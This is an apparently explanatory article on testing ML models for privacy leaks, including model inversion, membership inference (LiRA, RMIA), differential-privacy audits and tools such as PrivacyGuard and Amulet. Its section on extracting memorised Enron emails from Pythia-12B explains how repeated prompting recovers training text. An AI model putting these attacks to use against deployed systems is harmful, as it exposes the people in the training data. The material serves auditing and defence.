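None of the ten attacks tested reconstructed a dataset exactly. On a recogniser trained on 20,000 celebrity photographs, the PLGMI attack covered 18.5% of the photographs when the nearest photograph was chosen by structural similarity (SSIM). With 1,000 photographs, coverage was 100%, but probably only because each person had a single photograph, so any picture of the right person counted as a match.

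The numerical scores also conflicted with a visual comparison. Wen and colleagues took 1,000 photographs that were in all six of their training sets and asked the language model GPT-4o which of six reconstructions looked most like each original. For GMI, GPT-4o chose the reconstruction from the smallest training set 349 times and the one from the largest 54 times. Yet GMI's FID and SSIM were both better on the largest set. A recogniser trained on only one picture of someone has to learn the face from that picture, but with 20 pictures it learns something closer to an average.

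### When a second classifier is the judge

Nearly all recent studies measure an attack's success with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the target model. The attack counts as successful if this classifier gives the reconstruction the right label. Wen and colleagues show the weakness of this method with pictures that look like random noise but get the right label with more than 90% confidence.

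In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in 27 combinations of attack, model and dataset. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person.

| Attack and target | Source of the attacker's pictures | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini |
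|---|---|---|---|
| PLGMI on VGG16 | Other people in the same collection | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| IF-GMI on ResNet-18 | A separate collection of faces | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| PPA on ResNet-18 | A separate collection of faces | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI on ResNet-18 | Faces in museum artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% |

No attack reached 80% when Gemini judged the reconstructions. In the tests on undefended models, the second classifier accepted between 41% and 99% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected.

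The cause is the same as in a transfer attack. A picture that fools the target model often fools another model trained on the same data. In one test, the second classifier classified 89% of failed reconstructions as the target person. When Ho and colleagues gave it photographs of strangers with names assigned at random, it classified only 0.9% as the person named.

Gemini makes mistakes too. On real photographs, it recognised 94% of matching sets and rejected 96% of the others. But it accepted 23% of the reconstructions that most human raters had rejected, so some of its success rates may be too high. With human judgement as the reference, the second classifier's false-positive rate was 43.7% and Gemini's was 15.1%. This supports the main finding, but 43.7% is well below most of the rates based on Gemini's answers, so the size of the overstatement is less certain.

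### ART and the Model-Inversion-Attack-ToolBox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) includes MI-Face, which its *Model Inversion MIFace* page says works on any classifier that has continuous features and exposes its gradients. By default, the attack starts from an array of zeros, aims for 99% confidence and takes up to 10,000 steps. It has no setting for the clean-up steps from 2015. The page describes the output as "the inferred training samples", which is misleading because the attack only looks for an input that the model confidently assigns to a class.

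The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) also has a record reconstruction attack, described on its *art.attacks.inference.reconstruction* page. The attacker has the trained model and every training record except one. Suppose a very simple model stores only the average income of four applicants, 0.65, and the attacker knows that three of the incomes are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The fourth must be 4 × 0.65 − 2.1 = 0.5. For a more complex model, the attack searches for the missing record that best explains the trained model. Few real attackers know this much, but the attack is useful as a worst case.

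Qiu and colleagues built the Model-Inversion-Attack-ToolBox for their benchmark, MIBench. It has 12 attacks, including GMI, KEDMI, PLGMI, BREP-MI and LOKT, along with seven defences and nine measures of success. The tester chooses a public dataset for the generator and a private one for the target, and no person may appear in both. The installation instructions on Ecosyste.ms' *Model Inversion Attack ToolBox* page specify Python 3.10. Qiu and colleagues used 24 high-end graphics processors for their full comparison.

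In tests on 64 × 64 pixel images, PLGMI succeeded 99.8% of the time and GMI 15.3%. The label-only attack LOKT succeeded 83% of the time at this size, but only 33% at 224 × 224 pixels. These scores all come from a second classifier, so they probably overstate how many of the faces a person would recognise. PLGMI's images were much less realistic, as measured by FID, than those of PPA, which had a lower success rate.

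The table also includes PrivacyGuard, a library from Meta that tests language models for memorised text as well as testing for membership inference.

| Test | What it recovers | Access to the model | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART, MI-Face | An input for a class | White-box | None |
| ART, database reconstruction | One training record | White-box | All the other training records |
| Model-Inversion-Attack-ToolBox | Inputs for a class, mostly faces | White-box, scores or labels only, depending on the attack | Public pictures of the same kind |
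| PrivacyGuard, text extraction | Memorised text | Text output, plus token probabilities for one version | The opening of each training passage |

### Text that a language model has memorised

A language model writes one token at a time, so a tester can give it the start of a training document and see whether it continues with the real ending. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, describe two versions of this test. One generates a single reply and compares it with the ending, either word for word or allowing small differences. The other calculates the probability that the model would produce the exact ending, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

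p = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ.

With an ending of 50 tokens, p is 1% if each token has a probability of about 91%.

An attacker can also ask more than once. The chance of getting the exact ending at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the model has a 1% chance (p) of producing the known ending on each attempt, 69 attempts give an even chance of producing it at least once, and 230 give a 90% chance. The tester can calculate p by running the model once over the known ending, without generating any replies. A real attacker who doesn't know the ending would also have to work out which reply was genuine.

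Melis, Grange and colleagues tried both versions on Pythia-12B, an open language model whose training data includes emails from the energy company Enron. They picked 10,000 emails of at least 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. In one setting the model always chose the most likely next token, and in the other it picked at random from the 40 most likely, in proportion to their probabilities.

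| Result | Likeliest token | Random choice from 40 |
|---|---|---|
| One reply contained the exact ending | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| One reply matched more than 80% of the ending | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Exact ending had a probability above 50% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Exact ending had a probability above 1% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

With random sampling, one reply per email revealed about 200 of the emails, but a persistent attacker might extract about 680. A test that generates only one reply per email would miss most of those.

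The experiment has no control group of emails that the model never saw. Some endings, such as a standard notice, may be easy to predict without memorising that email. The results also depend on how the tester selects and cleans the emails, and Melis, Grange and colleagues warn that they may not have matched earlier work exactly. They knew of no other open-source library that systematically ran such extraction attacks, although garak has some probes for repeated training data.

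### Comparing two versions of a model

The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) recommends reporting attack success together with how close the reconstruction is to the target and how useful the model remains, because no single metric establishes inversion. Oksuz and colleagues likewise do not rank results on different scales, since 93% fidelity for a copied model and an SSIM of 0.90 for a reconstructed picture measure different security properties.

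A pass mark would also have to depend on the data. A rough likeness may be harmless if it shows a dog but serious if it shows a patient, and a face recogniser needs some information about the faces it recognises. As with extraction, a low score may only mean that the attack was weak.

A developer can test whether a new version of a model leaks more than the old one by running the same attack on both, with the same outside data and query limit. A judge then picks the reconstruction that looks more like the original, without being told which model produced which. Wen and colleagues used this forced choice to compare a face recogniser trained from scratch with one pre-trained on other faces. With 1,000 training photographs, GPT-4o chose the reconstruction from the pre-trained model for 989 of 1,000 targets. A result this lopsided is useful even though it doesn't measure how much either model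 leaks in absolute terms.

The measured success of an inversion attack can depend on which model is used to evaluate the reconstructions. Ho and colleagues tested a defence called TL, which freezes a network's early layers so that they learn nothing from the private photographs. Measured with a second classifier, the attack's success rate fell from 85% without the defence to 34% with it, but measured with Gemini it fell only from 29% to 25%. Rewording Gemini's prompt in a similar test changed the result by about three points, so TL may have done almost nothing to protect people's faces. It mainly stopped the target model's mistakes from transferring to the second classifier.

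The developer should also compare accuracy. Qiu and colleagues found that more accurate models were generally easier to invert, so a new version may leak less only because it has learned less.

Two versions of a language model are easier to compare because the comparison doesn't require a judge. The developer can calculate p for the same passages under both versions and look for increases. If p rises from 0.01% to 1%, the passage is still unlikely to appear in a single reply, but an attacker would need about 69 attempts instead of about 6,900 for an even chance of extracting it.

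## Membership inference tests: was this record in the training data?

An attacker who can't reconstruct anything from a model may still be able to tell whether a record they already hold was in its training data, which is called membership inference. According to *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025), the European Data Protection Board mentions this attack in its guidance on when a model counts as anonymous.

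### A guessing game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the test as a game between a challenger and an attacker:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads they pick a record from the training set (a member), and on tails a new record from the same population (a non-member).
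3. The attacker gets the record and its correct label. They can query the model and draw other records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin landed.

Random guessing is right half the time. The attacker can do better because training lowers the model's loss on the training records, sometimes far below its loss on new ones. A model with a large gap between the two losses is overfitted.

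The lender's linear model has only four parameters, so with thousands of applications in its training data it can hardly adapt to any one of them, though a large neural network can. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, gave wrong labels to 10% of an image classifier's training pictures, which a network can learn only by memorising them. The accuracy of a simple attack based on the model's confidence rose from 82% to 87%.

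### From one threshold to shadow models

The simplest attack flags a record as a member if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. Its weakness is that some records are harder to predict than others. Suppose the lender switches to a large network, and two applicants both repaid their loans. The first had a high income and no debt, and the network gives this applicant a probability of repaying of about 0.98 whether or not it trained on the application. The second had a low income and heavy debt, and the network gives this applicant about 0.70 if it trained on the application and 0.30 if it didn't.

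The first applicant's loss is about 0.02 whether or not the record was in the training data. The second's is 0.36 if it was and 1.20 if it wasn't. With a threshold of 0.1, the attack always flags the first applicant and never the second, so neither answer depends on membership. Raising the threshold to 0.5 gives the right answer for the second applicant, but the attack then also flags every easy applicant. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that setting the threshold separately for each record makes the attack much stronger.

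To infer whether a record was in the training data, the tester needs to know how a model's output for a record differs when the model has trained on it. Testers learn this by training their own "shadow models", whose training records they know. The first attack of this kind used the shadow models' outputs to train a second classifier to recognise members in general. Later attacks use shadow models to analyse each record individually.

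### The likelihood-ratio attack

The best-known of these is the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced. In its online form, it works as follows:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of the population, so that half of them include the record in question ("in" models) and half don't ("out" models).
2. Ask each shadow model for p, its probability for the record's correct label, and convert it to log-odds: φ = ln(p / (1 − p)).
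3. Calculate the mean and variance of φ for the "in" models and for the "out" models, and fit a normal distribution to each group.
4. Query the target model and calculate its φ for the same record.
5. Divide the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out).

The attack classifies a record as a member if Λ is above a chosen threshold. It uses log-odds because a normal curve fits probabilities and losses poorly. Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, and losses are skewed.

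For the applicant with heavy debt, the "in" models average 0.85 in log-odds and the "out" models −0.85. Suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the target model gives the applicant a probability of 0.75, or log-odds of 1.10. Λ is then more than 1,700, which is strong evidence of membership. For the easy applicant, the averages might be 4.0 and 3.9. If the target also gives 4.0, Λ is 1.02, which is almost no evidence either way. The loss threshold would have ranked the easy applicant as the more likely member.

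The online attack needs new shadow models whenever the attacker wants to check a new record. The offline form avoids this by using only "out" models, which the attacker can train in advance. It asks how surprising the target's answer would be if the record were a non-member:

Λ = 1 − Pr[Z > φ], where Z follows N(μ_out, σ²_out).

The indebted applicant's value of 1.10 is 3.9 standard deviations above the "out" average. A model trained without the application would give a value this high about once in 20,000 times, so the offline attack also points to membership.

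Developers auditing their own models have an easier job than an outsider because they know in advance which records to test. They can put each record in half of the shadow training sets and use the same shadow models to test every record. Training those models still takes a lot of compute. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, spent about 29 hours training 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10, compared with seven minutes for a single model.

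### Why average accuracy misleads

Two rates describe how well an attack works at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Many papers instead report balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers when half the records are members, or the AUC, which is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

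Carlini and colleagues show that these averages can hide an attack's failure to identify members. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the loss threshold had a balanced accuracy of 60%. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack should be surest of membership, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, all were non-members, so the attack was useful only for ruling out membership.

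Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. An attack might always be right about 0.1% of people, both members and non-members, with the attacker knowing which people these are. If it guesses at random on everyone else, its balanced accuracy is 50.05%. A useless attack that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody has the same balanced accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This changes the ranking of attacks on CIFAR-10:

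| Attack | Balanced accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with a second classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Shadow models, unusual records only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA, online | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The third attack has the worst accuracy because it makes no confident guess about 90% of the records. It still finds about seven times as many members as the second attack.

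### RMIA, a cheaper attack

LiRA needs many shadow models to estimate a mean and a variance for each record. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, propose the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), which needs fewer because it also compares the record with other records. For a record x, it first calculates

r(x) = (target model's probability for the correct label) / (average probability from the shadow models).

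It does the same for many comparison records z from the population. The score is the share of these records for which r(x)/r(z) is at least γ, a parameter set to 1 or more. The attack classifies x as a member if the score reaches a threshold β.

The target model gives the applicant with heavy debt 0.75, and the shadow models, half of which trained on the application, give an average of 0.50, so the ratio r is 1.5. The easy applicant's r is about 1. If γ is 1 and 990 of 1,000 comparison records have an r of 1.5 or less, the applicant with heavy debt scores 0.99. When γ is 1, the expected false-positive rate is 1 − β, so a β of 0.99 should flag about 1% of non-members. The offline version uses only "out" models, which did not train on the record, and scales their average up to account for the missing models that did.

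The advantage over LiRA is large with few shadow models and small with many, as these results for CIFAR-10 show:

| Shadow models | Attack | AUC | Members found at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LiRA, offline | 0.53 | 0.5% |
| 1 | RMIA, offline | 0.69 | 1.2% |
| 4 | LiRA, online | 0.67 | 1.4% |
| 4 | RMIA, offline | 0.71 | 2.9% |
| 254 | LiRA, online | 0.72 | 3.4% |
| 254 | RMIA, online | 0.72 | 4.3% |

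Researchers disagree about how LiRA compares with RMIA. Jebreel and colleagues cite work in which LiRA found substantially more vulnerable records than RMIA when the attacker had enough shadow models. Researchers also disagree about how much weaker offline LiRA is than the online form. Carlini and colleagues reported that it found at most 20% fewer members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the original code and got much weaker results, and in Jebreel and colleagues' tests offline LiRA found 3.3% of members while the online form found 10.3%. A developer who runs only offline LiRA may therefore miss most of the members that the online form would find.

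Lassila and colleagues have since proposed BASE, which matches or beats both attacks with less computation. With one setting of γ, online RMIA ranks records in the same order as BASE but needs many more queries.

### Differential privacy and its epsilon

These tests measure what particular attacks can find. Differential privacy limits what any attack could find, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

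Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, no single record affects the model. With an ε of 0.1, adding a record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, apart from δ, a tiny allowance for exceptions. Developers usually get this guarantee by limiting how far each record can move the parameters in a training step and then adding random noise. This takes more computing time and makes the model less accurate.

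This privacy epsilon has nothing to do with the perturbation budget in evasion tests, which merely shares its symbol.

A membership test can show that a procedure's privacy epsilon is at least a certain size. Let S be all the models for which the attack would answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of landing in S is the true-positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). The definition then says that TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which rearranges to

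ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If an attack finds 1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and δ is close to zero, ε is therefore at least ln 10, or about 2.3. The same reasoning applied to "non-member" answers gives a bound of only ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.01, so the audit uses whichever bound is larger.

By the same formula, if a developer can prove that ε is 1, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If an attack finds clearly more than that, the proof or the code has a mistake.

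### PrivacyGuard's test on CIFAR-10

Meta's library PrivacyGuard turns attack results into such bounds. It separates the attacks from the analysis. An attack saves a score for every record in a standard format, so the developer can try different thresholds and measures without retraining the shadow models.

Melis and colleagues demonstrate it with eight CIFAR-10 classifiers, one as the target and seven as shadow models, each trained on about 25,000 of the 50,000 training pictures. The target correctly classified 96.9% of its own training pictures and 84.8% of the test pictures. The AUC was 0.607 for online LiRA and 0.530 for offline LiRA. At the threshold where the attack finds 1% of members, they report an empirical epsilon of 2.37 for online LiRA and 1.11 for offline LiRA.

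By the formula, the online attack's epsilon of 2.37 corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, and the offline attack's 1.11 corresponds to 0.33%. The online attack correctly flagged about 250 members and wrongly flagged about 23 non-members. The training procedure was the same in both cases, so the difference in epsilon comes from the attacks. A developer who had run only the offline attack would have measured less than half the epsilon obtained with the online one.

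The epsilon that PrivacyGuard reports is not a sound lower bound. According to Melis and colleagues, the library calculates an epsilon at each of many thresholds, resamples the records to get a 95% confidence interval for each epsilon, and reports the largest upper limit. A lower bound has to come from the lower end of an interval, because the true epsilon should almost certainly exceed it. Picking the largest of many noisy results pushes the figure up further. Even for a perfectly private model, with an epsilon of zero, the upper limit would be above zero at nearly every threshold, and the library would report a leak.

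In the paper's own test of RMIA with the default settings, the interval for epsilon at the same threshold ran from −0.75 to 1.76, a range that includes no leak at all. RMIA did detect something, since its AUC of 0.567 was clearly above 0.5, but the interval is too wide to show how large the leak is at this threshold.

A developer could fix this by choosing the threshold on one half of the records and calculating the lower limit on the other half. For online LiRA, 250 right and 23 wrong flags give a rough interval of 1.9 to 2.8, so the developer could cautiously claim that epsilon is at least 1.9. If 2.37 is already an upper limit, the cautious figure is closer to 1.6. The model leaks in either case, though the evidence is less certain than 2.37 suggests.

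The resampling also treats the records as independent, although the target model trained on all its members together. PrivacyGuard includes a second method that accounts for this dependence, but Melis and colleagues demonstrate it only on artificial scores.

### ML Privacy Meter and its alternatives

ML Privacy Meter is an older library from the research group behind RMIA, and its repository contains the code for that attack. Melis and colleagues call it one of the two main open-source libraries for privacy auditing. Their description of its features seems to name two other libraries by mistake, but ML Privacy Meter apparently offers its developers' own attacks and an empirical epsilon from a single training run. Melis and colleagues say PrivacyGuard's single-run method gives a tighter bound.

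The other library they name, DP-Auditorium, looks instead for bugs in code that is supposed to be differentially private. It searches for pairs of datasets that produce suspiciously different results. This requires running the code dozens of times, which is impractical if each run means training a large model. The original LiRA code is in the TensorFlow Privacy repository, in a research folder from 2021.

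Chen and colleagues released a newer auditing toolkit with their 2026 benchmark.

| | ML Privacy Meter | PrivacyGuard | Chen and colleagues' toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | RMIA and others from the same group | LiRA, RMIA and a light attack without shadow models | LiRA, RMIA, confidence thresholds and several others |
| Models | Mostly classifiers | Classifiers and language models | Classifiers |
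| Main results | Attack success and empirical epsilon | AUC, accuracy and empirical epsilon | Accuracy, and success at very low error rates |

A developer who must report an epsilon would choose one of the first two. The third is more useful for finding which attack works best on a particular kind of model, because it can vary the data, architecture and training method one at a time.

### How realistic are the results?

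Jebreel and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated the danger of LiRA, partly because those studies attacked models that few companies would release. When Jebreel and colleagues reproduced the original CIFAR-10 set-up, the test loss was 71 times the training loss. They then trained models with standard methods to reduce overfitting, such as altering the images more during training. In a third version, they also started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

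| CIFAR-10 model | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Implied epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 4.6 |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 3.3 |
| Less overfitting, pre-trained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 1.7 |

The models became more accurate and leaked less, so developers have good reason to use these methods. But Jebreel and colleagues describe a meaningful epsilon as 1 or less, and even the best-protected model exceeds that in the last column, which applies the formula above to the column before it. The third row also covers only the pictures used for fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the ImageNet pictures leaked.

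They suggest using the ratio of test loss to training loss as a quick warning sign that needs no attack, and report that models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. But in their own results, a model trained on shopping records had a ratio of only 1.7, and LiRA still identified 4.5% of its members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, more than for the second model in the table. A model with a low ratio therefore still needs to be tested with an attack.

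Their second objection is that most studies choose the threshold using the target model's real members, which an outsider doesn't know. When Jebreel and colleagues set it from shadow models instead, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the less overfitted model's actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between target models.

Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish an audit mode, in which the tester knows which records were in the training data, from an attack mode, in which the tester doesn't. Audit mode is the right choice for a developer looking for the worst case, but it is a mistake to present its result as what a stranger could achieve.

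In their benchmark, simple confidence thresholds often beat LiRA. On CIFAR-100, a threshold set separately for each class reached 82% balanced accuracy, compared with 74% for LiRA. This is weak evidence against LiRA, because they trained only five shadow models, whereas Carlini and colleagues used 256. Their target model was also badly overfitted (99.98% accuracy on its training images and 62% on new ones), which makes any attack easier. On CIFAR-10, LiRA was less accurate than the confidence threshold, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found 1.4% of members, compared with 0.4% for the threshold.

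Pre-training alone may protect privacy much less than the table above suggests. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on CIFAR-100 for the benchmark, the accuracy of the confidence threshold fell to 58%, but an attack that predicts a separate threshold for each record still reached 73%. Their model was less well protected against overfitting than Jebreel and colleagues' models, and it classified 99.99% of its training pictures correctly.

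### When members and non-members differ in other ways

In the guessing game, members and non-members come from the same population, but real tests often break this rule. Suppose the lender trained its network on applications from 2019 to 2023 and uses applications from 2025 as non-members. If incomes rose in between, an attack could separate the two groups by income alone, and it might get a high AUC even if the model had memorised nothing.

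As an extreme case, Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models with non-members from a different collection of pictures. A plain loss threshold, which is weak in a fair test, had a strong AUC because the models were less confident about the unfamiliar pictures, but it still found few members at low false-positive rates. Offline LiRA did little better than guessing. The results for all the attacks reflected how they handle unfamiliar pictures more than how much the models leaked.

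The problem is especially hard to avoid with a language model trained on much of the public web. The only text certain to be missing from its training data may be text written after training ended, and newer text mentions newer people and events. A difference in topic causes the same problem, for example if the members are mostly news articles and the non-members are mostly fiction.

The best solution is to set aside a random sample of the data before training and use it as the non-members. If it's too late for that, the tester can train a classifier to separate the two groups using only the records, without querying the model. If the classifier succeeds, the groups differ in ways unrelated to the model, and the tester can't treat the attack's score as a measure of memorisation. A real attacker might still use such differences to guess who was in the data, and Jebreel and colleagues point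 out that shifts in date or subject can help attackers. Changing the model wouldn't stop that kind of leak.

### What a result says about one person

A membership test with a random split and a sound confidence interval can show that a training procedure leaks information about its training data. It can also show whether a new version leaks more than the old one under the same attack, or disprove a claim of differential privacy. It cannot prove that a model is private, because a stronger attack might find leakage that the test missed.

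Claims about one person are much harder to support, first because the tests usually assume half the candidates are members, while a real attacker may have a long list with very few members. On the original CIFAR-10 set-up, LiRA identified 10.2% of members at 0.1% false positives. If 1% of 10,000 candidates were members, it would correctly flag about 10 people and wrongly flag about 10 others. Jebreel and colleagues put the share of correct flags at 51%. At 0.001% false positives, that share rose to 95% for the same model, but it was only 67% for the less overfitted model and 49% for the pre-trained one.

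If 1% of candidates were members, the same calculation would give the loan applicant whose Λ was 1,700 odds of 1,700 to 99 in favour of membership, a probability of about 94%. If only one candidate in 10,000 were a member, the probability would be about 15%. Both figures assume that the normal curves are accurate far from their centres, where the tester has little data.

The result can also depend on chance in training. Jebreel and colleagues repeated their experiment 12 times, changing only the random seeds. Of the 4,833 pictures that LiRA flagged in at least one run at the strictest threshold, it flagged only 367, or 7.6%, in all 12. The overall ranking of records by risk was much more stable. A developer can therefore use the scores to find a broad group of vulnerable records, but protecting only the few at the top of one run's list may not be enough. Despite the instability, a released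 model may still expose the people whose records it happened to memorise.

Most tests give the attacker the complete record. Someone trying to find out whether a neighbour was in a hospital's training data may know their age and sex but not their blood results. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that fills in the missing features by minimising the model's loss, then checks whether the completed record looks realistic. With 40% of the features missing, its AUC was about 0.6, even though the attacker had white-box access. A match on partial features is also weaker evidence about one person, because several people may share them.

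## Testing several risks at once

A defence against one attack can make a different attack easier. For example, a lender that explains why it refused a loan can help applicants spot unfair treatment, but the explanations also make its model easier to copy. A developer who tested only for unfairness would miss the new risk of theft.

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) uses the term "intended interaction" for a defence's effect on the risk it was designed for, and "unintended interaction" for its effect on any other risk.

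### Predicting side effects

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, surveyed research on seven defences and eight risks. They found no studies of 14 of the 56 possible pairs. In several of the other pairs, the defence can increase the risk. Adversarial training makes membership inference easier. Differentially private training can make evasion easier, because it leaves training records closer to the boundary between classes. Training a model to treat groups equally can also make membership inference easier, because the model memorises some records from minorities.

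Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation explain most of these effects. They list factors that influence both, such as the model's size and how far the training records lie from its decision boundary. To predict an interaction, a developer looks up how the defence changes each factor and how that factor affects the other risk.

The factors often point in opposite directions. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors. Four point towards lower risk and two towards higher, but experiments showed higher risk. The method predicts this correctly only if an expert decides that one factor, the difference in how the model treats members and non-members, outweighs the rest. Its good match with known results may therefore be partly due to hindsight, although experiments also supported two new predictions.

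### ML-Doctor

*ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) combines extraction, inversion, membership inference and attribute inference attacks in one tool. The developer supplies a model and its training data. The researchers ran the attacks on 20 image classifiers, covering five architectures and four datasets.

Its main finding is that overfitting helps membership inference but hinders extraction. Across the classifiers, the success rates of the two attacks correlated at −0.82. An overfitted model has memorised much of its training data, which the attacker doesn't have, so the copy turns out different. As training increased from 10 to 100 passes through the data, membership inference improved and extraction got worse.

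Part of this pattern may come from how the study measured extraction. One architecture, ResNet18, classified 90.9% of test pictures correctly on Fashion-MNIST, and its copy had a fidelity of 92.7%. On STL10, a harder set of animals and vehicles, both figures were 52.4%. Without a baseline, high fidelity on an easy task doesn't show that the queries revealed much. Overfitting is also a poor defence against theft because it leaves the owner with a worse model.

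Private training had mixed effects. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, training with a privacy epsilon of 5.1 cut the accuracy of white-box membership inference from 72.1% to 50.0%, no better than guessing. That accuracy is an average, so it doesn't rule out a serious leak for a few people. Private training also raised the fidelity of stolen copies on CelebA from 80.3% to 90.3%, but lowered it on STL10 from 66.3% to 50.1%. Duddu and colleagues later listed the effect of private training on extraction as unexplored, apparently overlooking these results.

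### Amulet

Amulet is a PyTorch library that covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness.

| Risk | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | PGD | Adversarial training |
| Poisoning | BadNets, TextBadNets | Outlier removal, ONION |
| Unauthorised ownership | Extraction through queries | Watermarks, fingerprints |
| Membership inference | LiRA | Differentially private training |
| Attribute inference | Inferring a hidden trait, such as race or sex | None |
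| Data reconstruction | Fredrikson and colleagues' inversion attack | Differentially private training |
| Distribution inference | Inferring statistics of the training data, such as the share of women | None |
| Discriminatory behaviour | None | Adversarial debiasing |

Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second network that learns to predict each person's group from the model's outputs. Fingerprints identify a stolen model by features it shares with the original.

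The code for every risk has the same layout, with separate folders for attacks, defences and metrics. Most attacks and defences take a PyTorch model and some settings, and their results go straight to the metrics. A developer can therefore train one model normally and another with a defence, then run the same attacks on both.

Waheed and colleagues compared 11 earlier libraries, including cleverhans, ART, ML-Doctor and ML Privacy Meter, but not Foolbox or secml. None covered security, privacy and fairness together. All but one had a consistent interface, and five counted as easy to extend because they had a detailed guide for contributors. The researchers concluded that none of the libraries could evaluate unintended interactions. That seems too strict, because ML-Doctor can test private training against extraction, which fits Amulet's own definition of an unintended interaction.

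### Baselines on CelebA

Waheed and colleagues checked their code by attacking undefended classifiers that sort CelebA photographs into two classes. Their stolen copies reached a fidelity of about 94%, compared with about 81% in the ML-Doctor study. They suggest the difference arose because the models attacked in the ML-Doctor study were more overfitted.

The number of classes probably matters too. Amulet's target and copy were each about 91% accurate. With two classes, they had to agree on at least 82% of pictures, even if they never made the same mistake. ML-Doctor's task had eight classes and its targets were at most 74% accurate, so two such models could agree on less than half the pictures. The 94% agreement is therefore not evidence that Amulet's attack is better.

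Membership inference worked only weakly, even though Waheed and colleagues deliberately overfitted the target model, which scored 94% on its training data and 77% on new data. Online LiRA found 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Offline LiRA found 0.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

### Does adversarial training make theft easier?

Waheed and colleagues trained models with increasing perturbation budgets and then copied them. The table shows how the results changed between budgets of 0.01 and 0.10. The Census dataset contains personal records, and LFW contains photographs of faces. The last column gives correct fidelity, their term for the share of matching answers that are also right.

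| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Copy's fidelity | Matching answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 82.3% → 84.1% | 95.3% → 98.3% | 84.1% → 84.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.8% → 80.6% | 92.4% → 96.2% | 88.3% → 82.2% |
| LFW | 81.0% → 66.0% | 87.9% → 99.7% | 84.0% → 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.9% → 62.7% | 83.9% → 86.8% | 88.1% → 66.6% |

Fidelity rose overall on all four datasets, although on CIFAR-10 it dipped to 79% before recovering. Correct fidelity fell on three of them, mostly because the target models made more mistakes.

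A less accurate model may be easier to imitate, which could explain the result on LFW. For example, a target that gave nearly every face the same label would have low accuracy, and any copy could match it almost perfectly.

But lower accuracy doesn't explain higher fidelity in general. On Census, accuracy and fidelity rose together. Another Amulet experiment lowered accuracy without adversarial training by removing up to 40% of the training records as outliers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 70.5%, and fidelity also fell, from 86.5% to 83.6%. Fidelity didn't rise clearly on any of the other three datasets either.

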